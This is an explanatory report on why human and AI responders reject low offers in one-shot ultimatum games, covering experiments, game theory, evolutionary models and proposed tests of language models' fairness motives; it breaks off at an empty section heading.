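# Costly rejection by AI responders in one-shot ultimatum games

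## The ultimatum game and how human responders play it

The ultimatum game is a two-player bargaining game that economists and psychologists use to study fairness. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the division. If the responder accepts, each player receives the proposed share; otherwise, both receive nothing. Human responders regularly reject small offers, giving up some money themselves and making the proposer lose more. Costly rejection means rejecting an offer that would have left the responder better off.

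Researchers now also put AI systems in the responder's role, mostly language models (programs that produce text) and reinforcement-learning agents (programs that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward). This report focuses mainly on the one-shot game, where there is no later round and no one will learn of the responder's choice and act on it.

### The rules and the textbook prediction

For example, a proposer might have to split $10 with a responder in whole dollars. If the proposer offers $3 and the responder accepts, the proposer gets $7 and the responder gets $3. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. The responder cannot make a counter-offer, and both players know the rules from the start.

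Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, define the game as follows. The proposer divides a sum p into x for itself and y for the responder, so that x + y = p. The responder then chooses δ = 1 (accept) or δ = 0 (refuse). The proposer's payoff is δx and the responder's is δy. Because p is fixed, money is lost only if the responder refuses.

Game theorists solve the game by backward induction, first working out what the last player to move will do and then using that to work out the move before. The standard solution assumes that both players care only about their own money and that each knows this about the other.

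The responder moves last. If the offer is $2, accepting brings $2 and refusing brings $0, so a payoff-maximising responder, one that cares only about its own payoff in this game, accepts. The same is true of any offer above $0. An offer of $0 leaves the responder indifferent, because refusing it costs nothing.

The proposer can foresee that the responder will accept an offer of $5, $2 or $1, which would leave the proposer with $5, $8 or $9 respectively. The proposer therefore offers $1, or $0 if it expects an indifferent responder to accept. Slonim and Roth (1998), in *Learning in High Stakes Ultimatum Games*, derive the same pair of solutions for a game in which proposers divided 1,000 points in steps of 5. The proposer offers either 5 points or none, and the responder accepts.

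A responder might try to get more by announcing that it will refuse anything under $4. If the proposer believes this, its best offer is $4, and the responder never has to carry out the threat. Neither player could gain by changing its own plan alone, so the two plans form a Nash equilibrium. Güth and Kocher point out that every possible division of the sum is a Nash equilibrium outcome.

If the proposer ignores the threat and offers $1 anyway, the responder must choose between $1 and $0. Refusing would cost $1 and gain nothing, because no further offer will come in a single game. A payoff-maximising responder would accept, and the proposer knows this, so the threat is not credible. Game theorists exclude such plans with a stricter standard, subgame perfection, which requires each player's plan to be the best available from every point the game could reach, including points the plan was meant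 to prevent. Only the offers of $1 and $0 meet this standard.

The prediction assumes that players reason correctly and that they want only money for themselves. A costly rejection contradicts at least one of these assumptions. Güth and Kocher take human rejections as evidence against the second, and regard them as compatible with a broader sense of rationality that allows for emotions and concern about other people's payoffs.

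### What human responders refuse

*An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982) reports the first ultimatum game experiment, which used sums between 4 and 10 German marks. Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*, summarise the results for 21 pairs of players. The most common offer was an equal split (7 of 21), and the mean offer was 37% of the sum. Responders refused about a tenth of the offers, including one of 1.20 marks out of 4. When experienced players played a week later, the mean offer fell to 32%, only two proposers offered half, and responders refused 5 of the 21 offers.

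A sample of 21 pairs is small, but later work supports its result. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers and 25 countries. They included only standard games with real payments. Proposers offered 40.4% of the sum on average, and responders refused 16.2% of offers. Across studies, the average offer ranged from 26% to 58% and the refusal rate from 0% to 40%. The median sum was $10.

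The 16% rejection rate is an awkward benchmark for an AI responder because it covers only the offers that human proposers chose to make. Many of those were not far below half, so the rate can't be used to estimate how often people would refuse $1 out of $10. Rejection rates by size of offer are more useful. Güth and Kocher report that responders almost always accept offers of 40–50%, that acceptance falls as the offer shrinks, and that it quickly approaches zero below 20%. In the $10 game, then, responders will almost always accept $4 and will probably reject $1. Given this behavior, a proposer who wants money does best by offering 40% or half, and earns less by making the smallest possible offer, as the textbook solution recommends.

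These rates vary a good deal from place to place. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, a chapter of an economics textbook, compares Kenyan farmers with students in the United States. Nobody in either group accepted an offer of zero. The farmers were less willing to accept low offers, and almost half of them refused 30%. By contrast, in the single result from Peru in the data of Oosterbeek and colleagues, proposers offered 26% on average and responders refused less than 5% of the time. In Papua New Guinea the mean offer was about 40%, and responders refused a third of offers. Oosterbeek and colleagues tried to explain such differences with national scores for individualism, deference to authority, trust and several other traits, but none of these predicted refusals. Whether an AI system refuses "like a human" therefore depends on which humans it is compared with.

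People within one group differ too. Güth and Kocher describe an experiment in which half of the participants were classed as money maximisers and half as people with a preference for fairness. They also note a small minority, found repeatedly, who refuse offers of more than half. A responder's threshold, or minimum acceptable offer, is the smallest share they accept. An average threshold can hide a mixture of people who accept anything and people who insist on nearly half.

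How experimenters ask for a decision may also affect refusal rates. Under the strategy method, responders state what they would do for every possible offer before they see one. Oosterbeek and colleagues found refusal rates about 13 percentage points higher in studies that used this method, all of which asked for a single cut-off. Güth and Kocher looked at experiments that directly compare the strategy method with having responders react to an actual offer. They call the evidence mixed, with a tendency towards more refusals of unfair offers when the offer is real. The 13-point gap comes from comparing different studies, with different participants and sums, so the direct comparisons probably deserve more weight.

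Responders continue to reject low offers as they gain experience. Cooper and Dutcher (2011), in *The dynamics of responder behavior in ultimatum games*, combined data from seven papers in which people played repeatedly against changing partners. With experience, responders accepted high offers more often and low offers less often. If refusals came mainly from beginners who had not understood the game, acceptance of low offers should have risen with experience.

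### What happens when the sum is large

A responder who refuses 10% of $10 gives up a dollar. In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011) ask how many people who would refuse 1% of ten dollars would also refuse 1% of ten million. For years, experiments surprisingly suggested that responders behaved much the same whatever the sum.

Slonim and Roth found part of the reason in the design of those experiments. Working in the Slovak Republic in 1994, they varied the sum by a factor of 25, up to more than a quarter of an average monthly wage. Each participant played ten games against different anonymous opponents. Across all ten, refusals fell as the sum rose:

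| Sum (Slovak crowns) | Worth in hours of wages | Refusals, all offers | Refusals, offers under half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2.5 | 17.1% | 25.6% |
| 300 | 12.5 | 12.1% | 16.0% |
| 1,500 | 62.5 | 8.8% | 13.6% |

The pattern did not appear in the first game alone. Responders refused 3 of 14 offers under half at the lowest stake, 1 of 20 at the middle one and 4 of 15 at the highest, and none of these differences was statistically significant. Very low offers in the first game were also too rare to say much about. No proposer offered less than 30% at the lowest stake, and only five did at the two higher stakes.

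Andersen and colleagues wanted more low offers and much larger sums. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) describes their design and borrows it for language models. The experiment had 916 participants in villages in Northeast India and used sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees, or roughly 1.6 to 1,600 hours of local wages. The instructions to proposers included a long argument that a responder who wants money should accept any positive offer. Proposers offered 19% on average, less than half the usual share.

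Andersen and colleagues had enough low offers to see a clear effect of stakes. Responders rejected the same proportional offer less often when the sum was larger, and rejection rates approached zero for the largest sums. However, the instructions presented the game as a way to earn money, which may have discouraged concern for fairness. Polachek and colleagues also relay a warning from a later meta-analysis that the sample was modest for a study of stakes.

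In Oosterbeek and colleagues' regression on pooled data, the refusal rate is about half a percentage point lower for each additional percentage point of the sum offered, and it is also lower when the sum is larger. But a given increase in the responder's money reduces refusals far more when it comes from a larger share than when it comes from a larger sum. Human responders thus consider both their share and how much money they would lose by refusing, so someone who refuses 10% of a small sum may well accept 10% of a very large one.

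### Putting an AI in the responder's seat

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Developers then train it further to follow instructions. To use one as a responder, a researcher writes the rules, the sum and the offer into a prompt and asks whether the model accepts, or asks for the smallest amount it would take. The model usually picks words with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different answers, and researchers run it many times.

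Polachek and colleagues tested ten models as proposers, using the Indian instructions almost word for word and querying each model 150 times per condition. The wording of the prompt could influence the answers. It opens with an instruction to respond as if human, so the answers may be imitations of people. It also includes a promise of cash, which a model cannot collect, and the argument that a responder who cares only about money will accept any offer. A researcher who reused this text for responders would be giving them the textbook answer.

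The ten models' average offers ranged from 2% of the sum for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 45% for GPT-5.1. Only five models consistently, or almost consistently, offered more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game, where the second player cannot refuse. The paper concludes that the other five failed to distinguish the two situations. If a model doesn't account for the effect of a refusal when it proposes, its refusals as a responder should also be interpreted with care.

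The same experiment included DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. In one example, these steps mentioned a usual offer of 30–40% and studies in which people reject low offers. Such models have learned partly from accounts of how humans play the game, so a language model could refuse $1 out of $10 because responders normally do so in those accounts.

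A reinforcement-learning agent need not be trained on text. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and shifts towards the actions that have brought more reward. As the responder, it observes the offer and accepts or refuses it, and in the simplest design its reward is the money it ends up with. Because such an agent learns over many rounds, "one-shot" has to mean that its choice in one round doesn't affect the offers or rewards in later rounds. Early in training, it may refuse a good offer because it has not yet learned that accepting brings more reward. If its designer reduces the reward whenever the shares are unequal, it may instead learn to refuse because of that penalty.

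Counting rejections does not distinguish between these possibilities for human or AI responders. The question is whether an AI responder gives up payoff because an offer is unfair, even when rejecting it brings no later benefit.

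## Why refusing in a single game is evidence of a non-strategic motive

A proposer who offers $5 out of $10 may care about fairness or may want to avoid a refusal. Economists separate the two motives with the dictator game, where the second player cannot refuse. In *The nature of human altruism*, a review of experiments on costly helping and punishing, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) report that people give away much less in the dictator game than they offer in the ultimatum game. Much of the apparent generosity in ultimatum offers is therefore probably meant to avoid a refusal.

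A responder's refusal is easier to interpret than a proposer's offer. The proposer has already made the offer and the game ends with the responder's answer, so refusing can't change anyone's behaviour in the game. Any strategic reason for refusing has to come from outside it.

### The argument and its premises

The step from a refusal to a motive depends on four premises:

1. The responder understands that accepting brings the offer and refusing brings nothing.
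2. The responder values the payoff, so it would take $2 over nothing if it cared about nothing else in the situation.
3. Nothing the responder receives later depends on the choice.
4. The refusal is not an error.

If all four hold, the responder has knowingly given up something it wanted with no prospect of getting it back, so it must give weight to something besides its own payoff. That could be, for example, a dislike of having less than the proposer or a wish to punish greed, but this argument is not enough to tell which.

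Before the game starts, experimenters can check the premise that responders understand it. Rand, Tarnita and colleagues (2013), in *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game*, asked 140 people recruited online to work out both players' payoffs in two scenarios, and admitted only those who answered correctly. Experimenters can also check whether people who reason more carefully stop refusing. Yudkowsky's online article on decision theory, *Ultimatum Game* (2016), quotes one set of results in which responders accepted $1 out of $10 only 20% of the time. People who scored well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, accepted it about 26% of the time, so most of them still refused. Cooper and Dutcher's finding that experienced players accept low offers less often also counts against confusion as the explanation for refusals.

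Human responders almost certainly value the payoff, since they are paid in cash and refuse less often when the sum is very large. It is much less certain that an AI responder values the payoff, and if it loses nothing it values by refusing, it has made no sacrifice.

### Thresholds with and without a reputation

A responder might refuse a low offer to become known as someone who refuses low offers. Fehr and Fischbacher tested this by having people play two series of ten ultimatum games, each over 10 units of money. Proposers met a new responder in every game. In the reputation condition, proposers saw how their current responder had behaved in earlier games. In the baseline condition they did not, so a refusal could not earn the responder a better offer later. In each game, responders stated the lowest offer they would accept.

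The average threshold was about 3 units in the baseline and more than 4 with a reputation at stake. Thresholds jumped as soon as responders moved from the baseline to the reputation condition, and dropped just as quickly when the order was reversed. Of the 94 responders, 82% had a higher average threshold in the reputation condition, and the rest stayed at roughly the same level. Fehr and Henrich (2003), in *Is Strong Reciprocity a Maladaptation?*, report that no responder had a statistically significantly lower threshold in that condition.

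The extra unit or so that responders demanded is strategic, and it shows that they understood when a tough reputation would benefit them. They still demanded 3 units in the baseline, which is evidence of a non-strategic motive because a payoff-maximising responder would have demanded only 1 unit, or nothing.

Refusals in the baseline may still benefit later responders, though not the person who refuses. In a separate experiment, Fehr and Fischbacher had ten proposers meet a different responder in each of ten rounds. After a refusal, proposers raised their next offer by 7% of the sum, which benefited the next responder. Fehr and Fischbacher therefore call such refusals altruistic punishment. They define an altruistic act by its economic effects, as one that is costly and benefits others, so the label does not imply that responders refuse in order to help anyone.

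Participants might also doubt that a game is really anonymous and played once. Fehr and Henrich asked 120 people about this after a series of anonymous one-shot public goods games, in which group members decide how much to pay into a shared pot. Ninety-six percent said they had believed they would meet new people each time and stay anonymous. This is reassuring, but they had played a different game, and they were answering the researchers who had promised them these conditions.

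### Whether refusals are random errors

People sometimes press the wrong button or misjudge what is best for them. Refusing $1 by mistake costs only $1, so such mistakes could persist. In *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021) tested whether selfish responders who make errors could produce the refusals that experimenters observe.

They used quantal response equilibrium, a model in which players choose better-paying actions more often, but not always. If x is the share offered, a selfish responder accepts with probability

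e^(λx) / (e^(λx) + 1)

where λ measures how strongly the responder reacts to differences in payoff. At λ = 0 the responder accepts half of all offers, whatever their size. At λ = 4 it accepts an offer of 20% about 69% of the time. No value of λ brings acceptance of a positive offer below one half, because accepting always pays more than refusing. It accepts an offer of zero exactly half the time.

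Akdeniz and van Veelen examined pooled data from eleven experiments in which responders reacted to actual offers. The estimated acceptance rate for an offer of zero was significantly below one half, and people refused a range of low positive offers more often than they accepted them. Random errors by selfish players cannot explain these refusals.

A second version of the model predicts that zero will be the most common threshold and that each higher threshold will be rarer, because a higher threshold can only cost a selfish responder money. In eight experiments that used the strategy method, however, more people chose thresholds between 25% and 50% of the sum than below 25%.

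These tests rule out random errors by otherwise selfish responders, but not an error that pushes most responders in the same direction, as a habit might.

### The habit objection

Fehr and Henrich describe an objection they often hear from biologists and evolutionary psychologists. It holds that humans evolved in small groups where people met repeatedly, news of their behaviour spread, and anonymous encounters with strangers were rare. Someone who put up with bad treatment could expect more of it, so refusing a bad deal benefited them. On this view, people in the laboratory apply a rule suited to repeated encounters in a one-shot game, where it only loses them money.

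In the reputation experiment, people's thresholds depended on whether proposers could see their past refusals, which would not happen if people applied the same rule everywhere. Fehr and Henrich give a second example, in which one proposer makes the same offer to several competing responders. If more than one accepts, a random draw decides which of them gets the money. A responder can't be sure of punishing the proposer by refusing, because someone else may accept. The probability of refusing a 20% offer was 0.8 with one responder and 0.15 with five.

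This drop came entirely from what responders expected of each other. Those who believed that all the others would refuse were as likely to refuse as responders in the ordinary game. Fehr and Henrich point out that this kind of competition was probably as rare in human history as the one-shot game, so people are unlikely to have a habit for it. They also cite an exchange experiment in which players could pay to reward or punish a partner. When the price rose fivefold, players immediately did less of both.

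Defenders of the objection reply that people may never quite believe a game is anonymous, and may act on a small, possibly unconscious, expectation that someone will find out. A visible reputation would then strengthen that expectation and raise the threshold. Fehr and Henrich respond with their survey on anonymity, and complain that nobody has stated the unconscious version precisely enough to test.

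This response is weaker than the experimental evidence. A survey cannot detect an unconscious expectation, and a vague hypothesis may still be true. The increase from 3 units to 4 also doesn't show where the first 3 came from, since a person could start from an everyday rule and adjust it too little for the anonymous game.

The objection also conflates where a motive came from with what it is now. Suppose people become angry at low offers because anger protected their ancestors' reputations. A responder who is angry at an offer of $2 and would rather lose the money than take it still has a non-strategic motive, because the responder isn't refusing in order to gain anything.

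Refusing in a single game is weak evidence of a non-strategic motive only if the responder has no preference for refusing, follows a routine, and would take the money after a moment's thought. In humans, there is evidence against this explanation, because people quickly change the lowest offer they will accept and careful reasoners also refuse. An AI responder could have learned similar habits in training, and its developers can't assume that the human evidence applies to it.

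### How a willingness to refuse could evolve

The habit objection rests on the assumption that evolution could favour refusals only where reputations mattered. Rand and colleagues tried to show that it could also favour them in anonymous one-shot games. They simulated a population of 100 agents, each with an offer p it makes as proposer and a minimum offer q it accepts as responder. Every agent played every other, and strategies that earned more were more likely to be copied. Copying was partly random, so a strategy that earned less could sometimes spread. Occasionally, a new random strategy entered the population.

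Refusing could help an agent earn more than its opponent. Suppose one agent offers $4 out of $10 and accepts nothing less, and another does the same at $3. When the $4 agent proposes, the $3 agent accepts, so the $4 agent earns $6 and the $3 agent earns $4. When the $3 agent proposes, the $4 agent refuses and both earn nothing, which costs the $4 agent $3 and the $3 agent $7. Over the two games, the $4 agent earns $6 and the $3 agent earns $4.

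This advantage matters most when new strategies appear so rarely that only two compete at a time. With payoffs having only a weak influence on copying, Rand and colleagues calculate that the most common strategy then offers one third and demands one third. When new strategies appear constantly, each agent faces many different opponents, and relative advantage over a single rival matters less. The best strategy then is to offer half and accept anything. For rates in between, the most common strategy is

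p = (1 + Nu) / (4 + 2Nu) and q = 1 / (2 + Nu)

where N is the size of the population and u is the rate at which new strategies appear. If Nu = 2, agents offer 37.5% and demand 25%. Rand and colleagues put the average demand in human experiments at roughly 20–35%, so the model can produce realistic numbers.

Akdeniz and van Veelen argue that the model by Rand and colleagues produces high offers and rejection thresholds mainly because of how new strategies enter the population. Rand and colleagues drew each new threshold at random from the whole range between zero and the full sum, so newcomers demanded half on average. When thresholds in the population were low, newcomers therefore pulled the average up, even while selection pushed it down. Akdeniz and van Veelen replaced these draws with small steps up or down from the old value, and average offers and thresholds fell considerably. Rand and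 colleagues had also tried small steps and called the results qualitatively similar, so the two groups disagree largely about how much of the effect remains with small steps. Akdeniz and van Veelen could reach human levels only by making selection very weak.

A model that lets proposers learn about responders avoids this problem. Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000), in *Fairness versus reason in the ultimatum game*, showed that fairness evolves if proposers can learn something about which deals a responder has accepted before. Akdeniz and van Veelen built a more general version, in which a proposer knows the responder's threshold with some fixed probability. Refusing an offer always costs the responder money, but being the kind of responder who refuses can bring better offers. As the probability rises from zero, average thresholds rise too, and proposers begin to offer more even to responders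 whose thresholds they don't know.

These models explain how a willingness to refuse could arise. They are compatible with a non-strategic motive, since an individual may refuse out of anger without calculating any advantage. But the last model also suggests how a purely self-interested responder could benefit from refusing, even in a single game.

### Refusal as a policy

In the standard analysis, a responder's threat to refuse low offers is not credible. Yudkowsky compares three theories of rational choice on this point, including causal and evidential decision theory. Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects, which is accepting, because refusing cannot change an offer already made. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news. Once the responder has seen a $1 offer, refusing is no longer evidence of a better one, so this theory also recommends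 accepting.

Logical decision theory treats a choice as the output of a decision procedure that others may have predicted. If the proposer predicted the responder's answer before making an offer, the responder's procedure has already influenced that offer. A responder whose procedure accepts $1 will tend to be offered $1. In the version Yudkowsky discusses, the responder takes this into account even after seeing the offer, so it may refuse $1 even though refusing leaves it with nothing.

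This reasoning could also support extortion. A responder that predictably refuses anything under $9 would get $9 from a proposer that simply makes the best of the situation. If both players reason about policies, each has a motive to commit first to a demand that favours itself. Yudkowsky's article reports no formal solution to this problem, but proposes an informal rule. The responder first settles on a fair share, say $5 out of $10. It accepts any offer of $5 or more, and accepts a lower offer q with probability

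(5 / (10 − q))^1.01

Suppose the proposer offers $2 and keeps $8. If the responder accepted with probability 5/8, or 62.5%, the proposer would earn $8 × 5/8 = $5 on average, the same as from a fair offer. The exponent of 1.01 lowers the probability to 62.2% and the proposer's average to $4.98, slightly less than a fair offer would earn. The table shows the formula's results for other offers alongside the human acceptance rates that Yudkowsky quotes.

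| Offer | Accepted under the rule | Proposer's average | Responder's average | Accepted by humans | Proposer's average with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 83% | $4.99 | $3.33 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 71% | $4.98 | $2.14 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 62% | $4.98 | $1.24 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 55% | $4.97 | $0.55 | 20% | $1.80 |

The responder refuses offers below $5 only some of the time. If it always refused them, two players who disagreed by a cent about the fair share would both get nothing, and if it always accepted them, a proposer who predicted that would offer less. Proposers can use the same approach against extortion. If a responder demands $9, the proposer can offer $9 no more than 55% of the time, which leaves the responder with less than $5 on average.

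Human responders are much harsher than the rule requires. A proposer who offers them $1 can expect $1.80, far less than the $4.97 expected under the rule. Yudkowsky suggests that this harshness might make sense in a population where some people accept nearly anything. Suppose most responders accept $3 with probability 70%, which gives the proposer $4.90 on average, while a few accept it with probability 90%, which gives $6.30. If more than one responder in 14 is lenient, offering $3 pays better than offering $5. The other responders would have to refuse $3 more often to remove that advantage.

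The argument from refusal to motive is therefore incomplete. A responder following this rule may refuse even if it cares only about its own payoff, understands the game, makes no error and expects no later consequences. The argument must assume not only that nothing later depends on the choice, but also that the proposer did not choose the offer by predicting how this particular responder would answer.

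Anonymous experiments with humans nearly meet that condition. Proposers know roughly how people behave but nothing about the person they are paired with, and one person's policy hardly affects what proposers expect of people in general. Yudkowsky concedes that human players lack the detailed knowledge of each other that the theory assumes. He suggests that they may have acquired an instinct that fits the theory anyway, which would again be a claim about where the motive came from.

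People also demand less than they could when they have a chance to commit. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), some responders could announce a binding minimum before the proposer divided €12. A refusal left the proposer with €2 and the responder with nothing. A responder interested only in money should have demanded €10, since the proposer could do no better than accept the remaining €2. Responders instead demanded about half of the €12. Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain this pattern, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people use refusal mainly to get as much money as possible.

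### What one-shot means for a model with many copies

The condition that proposers cannot predict the individual responder is much harder to meet when the responder is a language model. A developer can run many copies of the same model at once, and they share the same tendencies. A proposer can therefore find out how the model will respond to an offer of $2 by asking another copy beforehand, repeatedly if necessary, or by looking up published results. The following argument about this situation is not an experimental finding.

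Suppose 1,000 copies of a model each play one $10 ultimatum game against a different proposer. Some proposers look up the model's threshold, the lowest offer it will accept, and offer exactly that. The rest offer $1. If the threshold is $1, the copies accept every offer and earn $1,000 in total. If it is $4, they earn $4 from each proposer who looked it up and nothing from the others. The higher threshold earns more in total if more than a quarter of proposers look it up, even though each refusal costs a copy $1. If all proposers look it up, every copy is offered $4 and none has to refuse.

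Each game in this example is played once, and nobody needs to learn of any particular refusal. But proposers know the policy in advance, much as proposers in Fehr and Fischbacher's reputation condition knew a responder's record. A refusal by one copy could then be part of a policy that earns the copies more money as a group, in which case it would not be evidence of a non-strategic fairness preference.

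It is doubtful that this explains the refusals of actual models. The total earned across copies matters only if the model's training or reasoning favours policies that increase it. A copy that cares only about its own game, and reasons causally, would still accept $1. Many experiments also have no proposer. The researcher writes a fixed list of offers into the prompts without adjusting them to the model's expected behaviour, so a policy of refusing brings no advantage there, although a model might apply it anyway.

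Researchers could test whether a model refuses low offers as a strategic policy by telling it in some games that the proposer knows which model it faces and how that model usually responds, and in others that the proposer cannot know this. If the model accepted lower offers when the proposer could not know, that would suggest its refusals were partly strategic. If the lowest offer it accepted stayed the same, the model might have a preference for fairness, but it might also be reciting a norm or have failed to take in the information.

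The pattern of acceptance across offers could also help show whether refusals are strategic. Under Yudkowsky's rule, the responder accepts each low offer at a rate that keeps the proposer's expected payoff just below $5. A model that always refuses $3 and always accepts $4 does not follow that rule, though it could still be following a cruder policy. For a model with many copies, then, a strict one-shot test needs a proposer who knows nothing about how the model tends to respond, as well as a game with no later round.

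## Which motive a rejection reveals

A responder that refuses $2 out of $10 with nothing to gain later could have at least four motives:

- It may dislike being behind. Accepting would leave it $6 behind the proposer, while refusing leaves both with nothing. Economists call a dislike of unequal payoffs inequality aversion.
- It may want to punish an unkind intention. The proposer chose to keep $8, and refusing takes the $8 away. Economists call this negative reciprocity.
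- It may be spiteful, which means that it prefers other players to have less, however they behaved and whoever is ahead.
- It may be unwilling to accept poor treatment, and would turn down an insulting offer even if that did the proposer no harm.

A spiteful responder gives up money without caring about fairness, so its refusals are not evidence of a fairness preference. The other motives lead to different behaviour outside the ultimatum game. A responder that dislikes getting less than the other player might refuse an unequal split that a lottery produced, while one that punishes intentions would accept it.

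### Putting a number on the dislike of being behind

The Fehr–Schmidt model, named after the two economists who published it in 1999, describes a player who cares about its own payoff and about the gap between that payoff and the other player's. The player's utility, or how much it values an outcome, is:

own payoff − α × (other's payoff − own payoff), if the player is behind

own payoff − β × (own payoff − other's payoff), if the player is level or ahead

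The envy parameter α is the weight a player puts on having less than the other player, and β is the weight on having more. If α = 0.5, each dollar by which the player is behind counts like a loss of 50 cents.

The responder's threshold follows from α. Set the sum to 1 and let the responder's offer be s, a share below one half. The proposer keeps 1 − s, so the gap is 1 − 2s, and accepting is worth s − α(1 − 2s). Refusing is worth 0, because both players get nothing and there is no gap. The responder therefore accepts if

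s − α(1 − 2s) ≥ 0

Solving for s gives the threshold s*, and turning the formula round gives the α that a threshold implies:

s* = α / (1 + 2α) and α = s* / (1 − 2s*)

| Threshold (s*) | Calculation | α |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 / 0.80 | 0.125 |
| 25% | 0.25 / 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 40% | 0.40 / 0.20 | 2 |
| 49% | 0.49 / 0.02 | 24.5 |

A responder with α = 0.5 values an offer of $2 out of $10 at 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1, so it rejects it. It values an offer of $3 at 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1, so it accepts it.

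The threshold, α/(1 + 2α), approaches 50% as α grows but never reaches it. When an offer is above 50%, the responder is ahead and β applies instead. An offer of 80% is worth 0.8 − 0.6β, which is negative only if β is greater than 1.33. A responder with such a high β would throw away its own money just to reduce its lead. The model therefore has no plausible explanation for the small minority of people who reject offers above 50%.

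When the rejection threshold is close to half the sum, a tiny change in it changes α enormously, so it is safer to compare AI responders by their thresholds than by α. The model also predicts that the threshold is the same share of every sum. A responder with α = 0.5 would refuse $2 million out of $10 million as readily as $2 out of $10, whereas Andersen and colleagues found that human refusals approached zero at the largest sums.

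Third, α measures dislike of the gap relative to the value of the payoff. If a language model disliked the gap slightly and didn't value its payoff at all, it would refuse every offer below half, which corresponds to an infinite α. A very high estimate may therefore mean only that the model doesn't value the payoff it gives up by refusing.

### Other motives behind the same threshold

Punishing an unkind intention can produce the same refusals. In the Falk–Fischbacher model of reciprocity, a player's utility is its own payoff plus

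ψ × (kindness received) × (kindness returned)

where ψ is how much the player cares about reciprocity. The kindness of an offer is the responder's payoff minus the proposer's, multiplied by an intention factor θ between 0 and 1. For $2 out of $10, this is −6θ. Refusing takes $8 from the proposer, so the kindness returned is −8. The product is positive, which means that answering an unkind act with another brings satisfaction, worth 48ψθ here.

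If the proposer could have offered $5, θ is 1. A responder with ψ = 0.1 then gains 4.8 from refusing, more than the $2 it gives up, so it refuses. If the proposer had no better offer to make, θ might be only 0.2. The gain then falls to 0.96, so the same responder accepts. Under the Fehr–Schmidt model, the proposer's other options would not affect the responder's decision.

In a simple model of spite, the responder's utility is its own payoff − σ × the other player's payoff, where σ is the strength of the spite. Accepting $2 out of $10 is worth 2 − 8σ and rejecting it is worth 0, so the responder rejects if σ is above 0.25. The Fehr–Schmidt model explains the same rejection as aversion to getting less than the other player, if the strength of that aversion, α, is above 0.33.

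An experimenter can separate the two motives by putting the player ahead. Suppose the player has $8, the other player has $2, and the first can pay 10 cents to destroy the other's $2. A player with σ = 0.3 pays, because destroying the $2 is worth 60 cents to it. A player that only dislikes inequality does not pay, because that would widen the gap. Researchers could easily offer a language model this choice.

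Among people, spite seems to explain only some refusals. In variants of the dictator game, 73% of players would give up 100 units so that someone else would gain 400, and almost nobody would give up a significant amount to hurt another player. *Short- and long-run goals in ultimatum bargaining*, however, links some behaviour in the ultimatum game to spite and finds that impatience predicts this behaviour.

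A responder who is unwilling to accept poor treatment may care little about the proposer's payoff. *Expectations in the Ultimatum Game* describes one version of this idea, in which people take a low offer as an insult because it suggests that the proposer expects them to put up with it. In *I'm Worth More than That*, Dunn, Makarova and colleagues (2010) found that people with a generally positive disposition refused more unfair offers. Dunn and colleagues suggest that such people have a higher sense of their own worth, but the correlation can't establish that.

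Refusing unfair offers also doesn't seem to indicate general kindness. In *Is costly punishment altruistic?*, Brethel-Haurwitz, Stoycos and colleagues (2016) found that extraordinarily altruistic adults refused unfair offers no more often than a comparison group. *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game is no evidence of strong reciprocity* (2012) likewise disputes that punishing unfairness and rewarding kindness come from a single preference for fairness. A model that refuses low offers may therefore be no more generous or cooperative than one that accepts them.

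The four motives predict different answers once the situation changes. The table shows what a responder with only one of them, strong enough to refuse an ordinary offer of $2 out of $10, would do:

| Situation | Dislikes being behind | Punishes unkind intent | Is spiteful | Won't accept poor treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person chose the offer over an equal split | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
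| A lottery chose it, and a person keeps the $8 | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses | Accepts |
| A lottery chose it, and nobody keeps the $8 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| A person made the offer but had no alternative | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses | Probably accepts |
| Refusing leaves the proposer with the $8 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses |

Real responders may have several of these motives at once, so experimenters measure how much the rejection rate changes between situations.

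### Offers that nobody chose

Blount (1995), in *When social outcomes aren't fair*, found that responders were more likely to accept a small offer from a random device than from a person. Because a random device has no intentions, this suggests that people reject small offers partly to punish unfair behaviour, not only because the payoffs are unequal. *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability and anger* similarly reports that people reject offers significantly less often when they believe they are playing against a computer.

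A computer opponent removes the unkind intention, but it may also remove the person who would have kept the larger share. Without that person, accepting a low offer no longer leaves the responder with less than someone else. A drop in rejections therefore doesn't show that people respond to intentions unless somebody still receives the rest of the money.

The matching test for a language model needs three prompts with the same payoffs. In the first, a person chooses the split. In the second, a lottery sets the split and a person receives the remainder. In the third, a lottery sets the split and nobody receives the remainder. If the model refuses less often in the second prompt than in the first, it is responding to intention. If it refuses even less often in the third, it is also responding to the other person's payoff, out of either spite or a dislike of getting less than they do.

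Researchers have run a related test that compares models' thresholds for rejecting offers from human and AI proposers. Its results are harder to interpret because a model might treat an AI proposer as acting on purpose, and the prompt may not say who benefits from the AI's share. Using a lottery instead of an AI proposer avoids the question of intent, and the prompt can state who gets the money.

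### The same offer with different alternatives

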